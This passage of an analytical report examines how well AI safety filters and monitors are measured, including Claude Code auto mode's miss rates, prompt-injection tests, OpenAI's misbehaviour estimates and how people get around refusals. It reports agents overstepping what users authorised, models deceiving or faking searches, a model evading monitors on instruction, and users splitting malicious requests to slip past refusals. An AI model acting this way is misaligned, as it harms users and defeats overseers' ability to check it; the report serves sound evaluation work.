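| August | Dangerous commands planted in test sessions | 1,053 | 89% blocked; human testers refused 13.6% |
| August | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Not given | 12% missed before fixes, 7% after |
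| August | Prompt-injection attempts | 720 | None succeeded |
| August | One customer's sessions | Not given | About 10% contained a block |
| August | Sessions already flagged for review | Not given | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval |
| September | Proposed actions, most of which the task didn't need | About 3,150 | 30% of unneeded privilege left open, weighted by harm |

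### Real mistakes and planted commands

The 52 actions in the March test came from Anthropic employees' sessions. An action entered the set only if the employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. A classifier might find those harder to spot too, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", which seems fair because the agent had actually attempted these actions while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

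Anthropic's filter would have missed fewer overreaching actions with the quick check alone, which missed 6.6% of them but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. On ordinary traffic, that change would reduce the block count by about 95%, even if the agents were trying to do the same things.

For the August experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also published the number of disagreements, which is enough to fill in the rest:

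| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. As with layered filters, the two tended to miss the same commands.

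The gap between 89% and 13.6% is far too large to be chance, but it may differ for developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompts. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Working developers may see that many prompts in a day.

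Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the experiment used. The 1,053 testers each made a separate decision, but if the vendor reused 20 commands, the classifier had closer to 20 separate trials. The commands were also blatant and probably had little to do with what the tester had requested, so they were easier to block than the March actions, to which the user often seemed to have agreed. The fall in misses from 17% to 11% is therefore poor evidence that auto mode improved, and 11% is also within the March interval. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out the remaining 11% and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

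Anthropic also cites users' 97% approval rate as evidence that they click through prompts by reflex, but this is much weaker evidence than the experiment. If 99% of prompts are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. Users' 3% refusal rate is higher than auto mode's 0.4% false-block rate, but that doesn't show that people are the stricter filter, because the two rates cover different sets of actions and people also refuse harmless commands when they want the work done another way.

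### The 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered, and the researchers placed forbidden items with similar names next to the permitted ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the queue also held a shared job with almost the same name. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

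| | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It blocked 19% of unauthorised actions and 20% of authorised ones, so on these totals it did no better than blocking a fifth of all actions at random.

Auto mode's results varied by task, which the totals don't show. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Restarting services accounted for 13 of the 22 false blocks, partly because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted again.

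Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. The test environments listed their jobs and stored files in files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it often edited the list instead. In many real projects, such an edit would delete nothing, or the user could reverse it. The gap is serious for teams that control their servers through files like these. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

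A language model judged which actions were authorised, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. If the model was wrong at the same rate across all 253 actions, it misjudged about 30 of them. Even if all of those were authorised actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of tasks, and the two results are compatible. Anthropic had found that auto mode struggles to judge how far a user's permission extends, and nearly every case in the outside test depends on that judgment. Nobody has published the real mix of dangerous actions, but suppose one in ten resembles the ambiguous cases, with 81% missed, and the rest resemble the planted commands, with 11% missed. The overall miss rate would then be 18%, close to Anthropic's figure.

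The researchers also ran the same requests with no permission filter. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without auto mode and 42 with it. The filter made 49 blocks, but the agent safely completed only four more tasks, and with one run per request, that difference could be chance.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode. No attack succeeded. If the 720 runs per model were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on each model's attack success rate. If the ten runs of each scenario are counted as one observation, the bound is about 4%. The higher figure is the better guide for a user who may face a scenario outside the test.

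Auto mode explains little of the zero. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 runs, so the filter had almost no attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded.

The same test included GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, or 95 fewer successes in 720 attempts. OpenAI's filter therefore had a much larger measurable effect than Claude Code's, even though Claude Code was safer overall.

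Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older Claude model, so the test didn't measure how auto mode would fare against an attacker who adapted to it. A security researcher's tailored attack on auto mode succeeded in three or four of every five runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In the researcher's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode exists for convenience and that its classifier is a best-effort safeguard that doesn't guarantee security.

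Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a test that was more likely to find weaknesses. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, showed Anthropic some that had worked, and withheld a separate set. After Anthropic's fixes, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the withheld set, it would now miss about 8%. The published fall from 12% to 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had seen.

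The result is good evidence that the fixes work on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. It is weaker evidence that they would hold up against a determined attacker, because Anthropic doesn't describe a further round in which Apollo adapted its attacks to the improved filter. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure the filter separately from the model. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and had the agent propose actions that the tasks didn't need. In one task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. An unneeded action there would redirect a different regular payment to an attacker.

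The researchers gave each unneeded action a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Auto mode allowed 30% of the total weight, with a 95% interval from 26% to 34%. The standard versions of the four other defences allowed between 8% and 13%. Auto mode would also have allowed every action required for 74 of the benchmark's 581 attacks, or 13%.

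An attack success rate doesn't reveal this weakness. If the model ignores a planted instruction, it never proposes the attacker's action, so the attack fails even if the filter would have allowed that action.

The 30% includes harmless actions that auto mode allows by design, so it isn't a miss rate for dangerous actions. Auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions that the tasks entitled the agent to take, while the other defences refused 5% to 40% of the same actions. The set-up was also artificial, because the researchers had to put each proposed action in the agent's background instructions. When they put it in the user's message, auto mode allowed everything.

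### Blocks in a tenth of sessions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a business software company, found at least one auto mode block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May. Anthropic's August announcement presents the figure as "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

A filter that never encountered a dangerous action could produce the same figure. Assume that a session contains 26 harmless actions that the filter checks, and that each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block. The share of sessions with at least one false block would be

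1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 9.9%

Gusto hasn't published its number, so the 26 is an assumption, but a plausible one. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded 4,265 coding-agent sessions, mostly from their own research work. The median session had 25 tool calls (individual actions such as running a command or opening a file), the mean was 101, and the busiest tenth had at least 176.

Those totals include reads and edits that auto mode's classifier doesn't check. If it checked half of the calls, the median session would have about a 5% chance of a false block, and a session with 176 calls would have about a 30% chance. A rate near 10% across all sessions wouldn't be surprising.

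The calculation doesn't show that Gusto's blocks were false. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate on its own employees' sessions in March, and Gusto's rate could differ. False blocks also probably cluster, because an agent may run the same harmless command repeatedly, and clustering would reduce the number of sessions affected. But the 10% figure can't show that the filter did useful work, because it counts useless blocks the same as useful ones. With the quick check alone and its 8.5% false-block rate, about 90% of such sessions would contain a false block, which Anthropic's reasoning would treat as a sign of far more "real work".

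Individual blocks are better evidence. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he had seen made sense. Anthropic describes one of its own sessions, in which auto mode flagged commands that would have killed processes across roughly two thousand groups of containers and shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Preventing one such accident could justify many false blocks. But companies naturally choose their best examples, and Gusto could learn much more by reading a random sample of 100 blocks.

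### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic came closest to measuring actual harm when it examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade any harm from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

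These percentages don't give the risk per session, because Anthropic hasn't published how often it flagged manual and auto mode sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 in auto mode. Of the flagged sessions, 63 manual ones and 72 in auto mode would be harmful, so auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm per session. The same is true whenever Anthropic flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Both percentages leave out harm in unflagged sessions.

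Users also chose their own mode. The Gusto engineer who praised auto mode turns it off for work on live infrastructure, where a mistake is most likely to reach a severity of 7. If others do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. But agents in auto mode can work longer without stopping, which gives them more opportunities to cause harm.

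Manual approval may not have involved much review, either. By June, 5% of active command-line users had set Claude Code to run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw. Randomly assigning comparable sessions to each mode and grading a sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions would give a much better comparison.

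### The comparison each figure supports

| Figure | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|
| 17% and 5.7% missed | Auto mode against no permission checks, on the overreaching actions and data leaks tested |
| 0.4% false blocks | The full filter against its quick check alone, on Anthropic employees' work |
| 89% against 13.6% blocked | Auto mode against paid testers, on blatantly dangerous commands |
| 12% falling to 7% missed | The filter before and after one round of fixes, on Apollo's attacks |
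| No successes in 720 attempts | Claude Code against Codex, with model and filter together, on attacks written in advance |
| 81% missed | Unauthorised against authorised actions (81% and 80% allowed), on ambiguous tasks |
| 30% of unneeded privilege left open | Auto mode against four other defences, on AgentDojo tasks |
| Blocks in 10% of sessions | The same customer's sessions in different months, as a measure of how often work is interrupted |
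| Serious harm in 2.4% against 6.3% | Flagged auto mode sessions against flagged manual sessions |

Nobody has published a comparison of auto mode with a developer who reads every command carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such a person. Despite the favourable results, Anthropic still recommended in its August announcement that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

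## How to estimate what a filter misses

In World B, the filter stops only 30% of harmful requests. Suppose the operator has reviewers read 1,000 blocked requests and 1,000 allowed ones. They would find about 600 harmful requests among the blocked and 7 among the allowed. The filter stopped 600 of those 607, so its recall would seem to be 99%.

The mistake is to ignore that the reviewers read one in 50 blocked requests but only one in 9,950 allowed ones. Scaling each group up to its full size turns the 600 into 30,000 and the 7 into about 70,000, which gives the correct recall of 30%.

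### Verification bias and selective labels

In medicine this mistake is known as *verification bias*. Doctors usually perform a biopsy only on patients whose screening test looks abnormal, so they seldom learn which of the others are ill. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people screened for cancer:

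| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Under this assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan's recall is only 57%.

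Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had a verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised.

When reviewers find few misses, one more or one fewer can change the corrected recall a lot. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no misses. A single miss would have cut that to 70%. Better filters make this problem worse because they leave fewer misses to find.

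The correction also fails if something besides the test result influences who gets checked. An AI company may read allowed conversations mainly when a user complains or an account already looks suspicious. Those conversations probably include more misses than average, so scaling up from them would overestimate the total number of misses.

Machine learning researchers study a related problem called *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a problem in which past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

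Judges may also act on things that never enter the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. In that case, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data can generally only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among cases that look alike in the records, those with known outcomes are typical, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. An operator that selects the allowed requests at random from all of its traffic meets both conditions without assuming anything about how the filter works.

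### Reading a random sample

If reviewers read 5,000 random allowed requests, they would expect to find about 35 harmful ones in World B and 0.5 in World A, where the filter's recall is 95%. They could easily distinguish the two worlds from this sample, even though the block counts are identical. One reviewer would need about a month to read the sample at two minutes per request.

The sample is worse at measuring the number of misses. Finding 35 in World B would put the daily total between 48,000 and 97,000. In World A, the reviewers would most likely find none. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 6,000 misses a day. With 19,000 true blocks, that means recall is at least 76%, which is useful to know but far from showing that it is 95%. Reviewers would have to read about a million requests to find 100 misses in World A.

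A sample is likely to miss harms that are very rare relative to its size. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of an event that occurs 0.003% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would require 30 million.

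Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, which means sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. One place to look is just below the filter's blocking threshold. Suppose 100,000 of World A's allowed requests scored just below it, including 800 of the 1,000 misses. If reviewers read 2,500 of these and 2,500 of the other 9.85 million, they would expect to find about 20 misses in the borderline group. Each request they read there represents 40, so they would estimate about 800 misses in that group. A purely random sample of 5,000 allowed requests would probably have found none.

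They would probably find none in the larger group, which could still contain almost 12,000 misses. The borderline sample is good at finding requests that the filter nearly caught, but if an attacker has found wording that the filter gives a low score, their requests will land in the larger group. Operators should therefore also choose some of the sample using signals that don't come from the filter, such as an account's history or a different model's verdict.

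### Labelling errors

Reading a million requests by hand is impractical, so companies use AI models to label large samples. When harmful requests are rare, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of harmless ones can make the estimate far too high. Suppose 100 of a million allowed requests, or 0.01%, are harmful. A labeller that recognises 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. The estimated share of harmful requests would be 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true figure.

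The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the same formula that corrects an attack success rate for a judge's mistakes. Here it gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But if the labeller's false positive rate were actually 0.11% and the operator assumed it was 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.021%, about twice the true value. If the actual rate were 0.09%, the correction would give a negative number. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 requests known to be harmless.

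It is usually easier to have people check everything the labeller flagged. They would need to read about 1,090 requests instead of a million, and could discard the 1,000 or so false alarms. This wouldn't find the ten harmful requests the labeller missed, so the operator would still need to estimate the labeller's recall.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 shows how much an estimate of what a filter misses depends on the false positive rate. It reports that, in conversations representative of real use, a monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On a separate set of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%.

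If both figures held for real traffic, the errors would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But precision depends on how common deception is in the set, so it may differ in real traffic. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 1%, the true rates would be 4.6% and 1.3%, and with a false positive rate of 2%, 3.4% and 0.1%. OpenAI's conclusion that the newer model deceives less often holds in each case, but the improvement ranges from about twofold to nearly thirtyfold.

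### Letting some blocked items through

Payment companies have the same problem as bail judges. If a filter blocks a payment as fraudulent, the cardholder never gets a chance to dispute it, so the company never finds out whether the filter was right. Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at Stripe, explains the company's solution in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waited to see which ones turned out to be fraudulent.

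In Manapat's invented example, a filter scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so the filter would have caught about 80,000 frauds, with a precision of 80%. Another 10,000 frauds are found among the 900,000 payments that scored below 50. Recall is 80,000 out of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

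A *hold-out* like this also helps with training. Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse after the company retrained it a year later with the same method. The old model had blocked the obvious frauds, so the new one had few of them to learn from. Giving each released payment a weight of 20 restores the original mix.

Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the filter is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. A payment released with a probability of 1 in 100 counts as 100 payments in the estimate. He imagines the risk team budgeting perhaps $10,000 a month for the fraud this allows.

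No one could set such a budget for help with a nerve agent. Unlike a stolen payment, which costs a known amount that someone can refund, dangerous instructions can't be taken back once a user has read them. In World A, a 5% hold-out would let through another 950 harmful requests a day, nearly doubling the total.

An AI company would also learn less from hold-outs than Stripe does. Stripe uses the released payments to estimate how many of its blocks were justified, and it learns about misses from cardholders' complaints about payments the filter allowed. Few people complain when a chatbot helps them do something harmful. An AI company can also often judge a blocked request by reading it, without answering it. A hold-out could add evidence of what users would have done next, which may be worth having for mild categories such as crude language but not for weapons.

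### Planted tests

A company that can't find enough real misses can create its own harmful items and see how many get through. US airports have been tested this way. In 2015, screeners checked 708 million passengers and found a record 2,653 guns in their carry-on bags, according to CNNMoney's *Record 2,653 guns found in carry-on bags last year* (2016). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, said training was making its officers "more adept" at finding them.

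In the same year, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that government officials confirmed the figure to CNN. The results were classified, and John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told a Senate committee only that they were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. His statement, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), describes tests at eight airports by auditors without special training. The press had described specialist "red teams" at dozens of airports, so at least some details in the early reports were probably wrong.

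Combining the two figures gives an unreliable estimate of how many guns screeners missed. If screeners catch 3 in 70 guns, then 2,653 seizures would mean that passengers carried about 62,000 guns and got 59,000 of them on board. The estimate is very imprecise, because 3 catches in 70 tests are consistent with a recall anywhere from 1% to 12%. It also assumes that screeners find real guns as rarely as they found the test items. The investigators were trying to hide mock explosives and weapons, while many of the passengers may have forgotten that they had a gun in their bag. A record number of seizures is therefore compatible with a 96% failure rate, and the failure rate is the better guide to how the checkpoints would handle someone trying to get past them.

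Bruce Schneier had long argued that airport screening doesn't need to catch everything, because getting caught with a bomb or a gun has serious consequences, and even a moderate risk of arrest may deter an attacker. He still called these results bad in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015). His argument applies less to AI companies, since someone whose request gets blocked can usually try another.

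Test results also depend on who runs the test. The US Government Accountability Office found that screeners did much better in the TSA's own covert tests when TSA staff from local airports ran them than when outside contractors did, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Screeners may have recognised their colleagues, or the colleagues may have made the tests easier. An AI company that writes its own planted requests risks the same bias.

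Planted tests are especially good at finding filters that aren't working at all. One planted request a week on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have exposed the missing biological-weapons classifiers almost immediately, instead of after nearly a year.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60% of the fish. This method is called *capture–recapture*, and a company with two detectors can also use it to estimate the number of harmful requests.

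Suppose detector A finds 400 harmful requests in a month's traffic and detector B finds 300, with 240 in common, and reviewers have confirmed that all of them are harmful. Detector A found 240 of B's 300, so its recall seems to be 80%. If its 400 catches are 80% of the total, there were 500 harmful requests. In general,

estimated total = (A's catches × B's catches) / catches in common

Together the detectors found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different requests out of an estimated 500, so both missed about 40. The method works for rare harms because it needs no sample of allowed traffic.

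The formula assumes that the detectors' successes are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose there were really 800 harmful requests, and 300 of them used a disguise that defeated both detectors. The detectors would still find 400 and 300, with 240 in common, so the formula would give a total of 500. That would imply 40 missed requests, when the detectors had actually missed 340.

Even partial correlation between the detectors makes the estimated total too low. If both tend to catch the easy requests, their catches overlap more than they would if the detectors were independent. As with layered filters, two language models trained on similar examples will probably miss similar things. Detectors that work very differently, such as a text classifier and tips from the public, are a better choice. But if they specialise in different harms, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too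 high.

According to the newsletter AI News, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to monitor tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, along with others that they hadn't. By the formula, its recall would be 100%. But employees are most likely to notice and report blatant incidents, which would also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. The result shows that the monitor catches blatant incidents but is weak evidence of how well it catches subtle ones.

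### OpenAI's estimates from real traffic

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed estimates of how often its models misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at the company sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5. They removed identifying information and had GPT-5 grade the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the replies came from the deployed system, the results are close to the true prevalence.

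For GPT-5.4, the graders flagged disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies, harassment in 63, help with violent wrongdoing in 16 and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7. Even the self-harm rate comes to 37,000 replies per billion. Labelling errors can distort rates this low. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 harmless replies in every 100,000, those errors would account for more than half of the self-harm figure. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

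The estimates let readers compare real traffic with OpenAI's fixed tests, which use difficult prompts from past conversations. The table shows the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in some categories.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Flagged replies per 100,000 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
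| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |

The test results and the rates in real traffic moved in the same direction for self-harm, hate and sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the real rate fell by only about a seventh, although the test results made it look as if OpenAI had solved the problem. For extremism, the test found no failures in either model, while the real rate rose more than fivefold. The earlier rate comes from only about two replies, so the size of that rise is very uncertain.

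Williams and colleagues also tested the forecasting method behind OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a new model writes new final replies to old conversations, by applying it retrospectively to earlier models. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its real rates. Across all categories, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

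Overall, the forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. For harassment, the forecasts for three successive models were all too low, by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. If the forecast for Sol was off by as much, the real rate would be about 15 to 17 per 100,000 instead of the forecast 8.6, though OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main source of error.

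OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these comparisons, because without them nobody could know how far to trust its forecasts. Williams and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.4's traffic contained no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of 0.003% or more is less well supported. It assumes that their automated audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Their evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, but that was fairly common.

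Estimates for agents have a further weakness, which is that a monitor may catch a smaller share of one model's misbehaviour than another's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. A falling flag count, like a falling block count, can therefore mean either that there was less to catch or that more was missed. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved, so weaker detection is probably not the whole explanation.

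### What outsiders can check

Williams and colleagues left a good deal of traffic out of their ChatGPT estimates: Temporary Chats, business accounts, developers' use of the models, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to train on their data. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions. But someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing, and either would keep them out of the sample. Sampling more of the remaining users would not correct for that.

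Outside researchers generally can't see private conversations. As a substitute, Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants agreed to share. They had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old.

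Estimates based on WildChat were much less accurate for the misbehaviour most typical of agents, such as lying about a tool's results. The average error in those categories was about 37 times as large as in the others. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to recognise. However, hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error only slightly.

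Only OpenAI could show that WildChat works fairly well, because the comparison required its private data. Other companies could run the same check on their own models and publish the size of the errors. Until they do, outsiders who use WildChat to estimate a rate for another company's model can't tell whether the estimate is off by a factor of three or thirty.

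## From a blocked request to a prevented harm

Suppose a company knew its filter's recall exactly. It would know how many harmful requests the filter stopped, but it still couldn't say how much harm that prevented. For a single blocked request,

harm prevented = severity × (chance of harm if answered − chance of harm after the block)

Severity is the damage the person's plan would do if it succeeded. The chance of harm after the block depends on what the person does next. It falls to zero if they give up, but doesn't change if they get the same answer from another model five minutes later. The block also prevents nothing if the answer would have told them nothing they couldn't find with a search engine.

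### A lower recall that prevents more harm

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a week. Of these, 990 ask for things like crude scam messages, which anyone could copy from the web, and answering one adds $10 of damage on average. The other ten ask for help breaking into hospital computers, and answering one adds $100,000. The company running the service can choose between two filters.

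| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Minor requests stopped, of 990 | 940 | 591 |
| Serious requests stopped, of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Recall | 94.2% | 60.0% |
| Damage prevented if everyone blocked gives up | $209,400 | $905,910 |
| Damage prevented if nine in ten serious users get the same help elsewhere | $29,400 | $95,910 |

The narrow filter misses 400 requests and the broad one only 58, but 399 of the narrow filter's misses are minor and together add less than $4,000 of damage. Weighting recall by damage gives the narrow filter a score of 90% and the broad one 21%. Sharma and colleagues used this kind of weighting for the actions that auto mode allowed.

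The last row of the table is more troubling for both filters. When most serious users find help elsewhere, the narrow filter prevents 89% less damage, but its log is the same.

### What people do after a block

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the user's reports mentioned locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these *open-weight* models and run them on their own computer, where no provider can block a request or close an account.

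The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but it doesn't seem to have achieved much. OpenAI found YouTube videos with at most four views and tweets that typically had no engagement. The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. ChatGPT's help might have made the campaign more effective, so the refusal may have prevented some harm, but there is no way to tell how much.

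After a refusal, some people stay on the same service and change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked directly for malicious code and was refused by the model. The developer then asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A log of these requests would show several successful refusals followed by ordinary programming help.

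Bans don't always end an operation either. The Russian campaign "Stop News", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, returned in 2025 and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. An operation that Anthropic found on Claude came from an actor OpenAI had already banned. One China-linked network kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts. Blocking a whole country has similar limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that Russian operators got around the block with VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

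These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often, because they cover only people the companies caught. OpenAI can see a banned user who returns to ChatGPT and makes a recognisable request, but it usually can't see one who switches to an open-weight model or gives up. The reports could therefore make displacement look either more or less common than it is. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) helps a little because it covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini, but it too includes only activity that somebody noticed.

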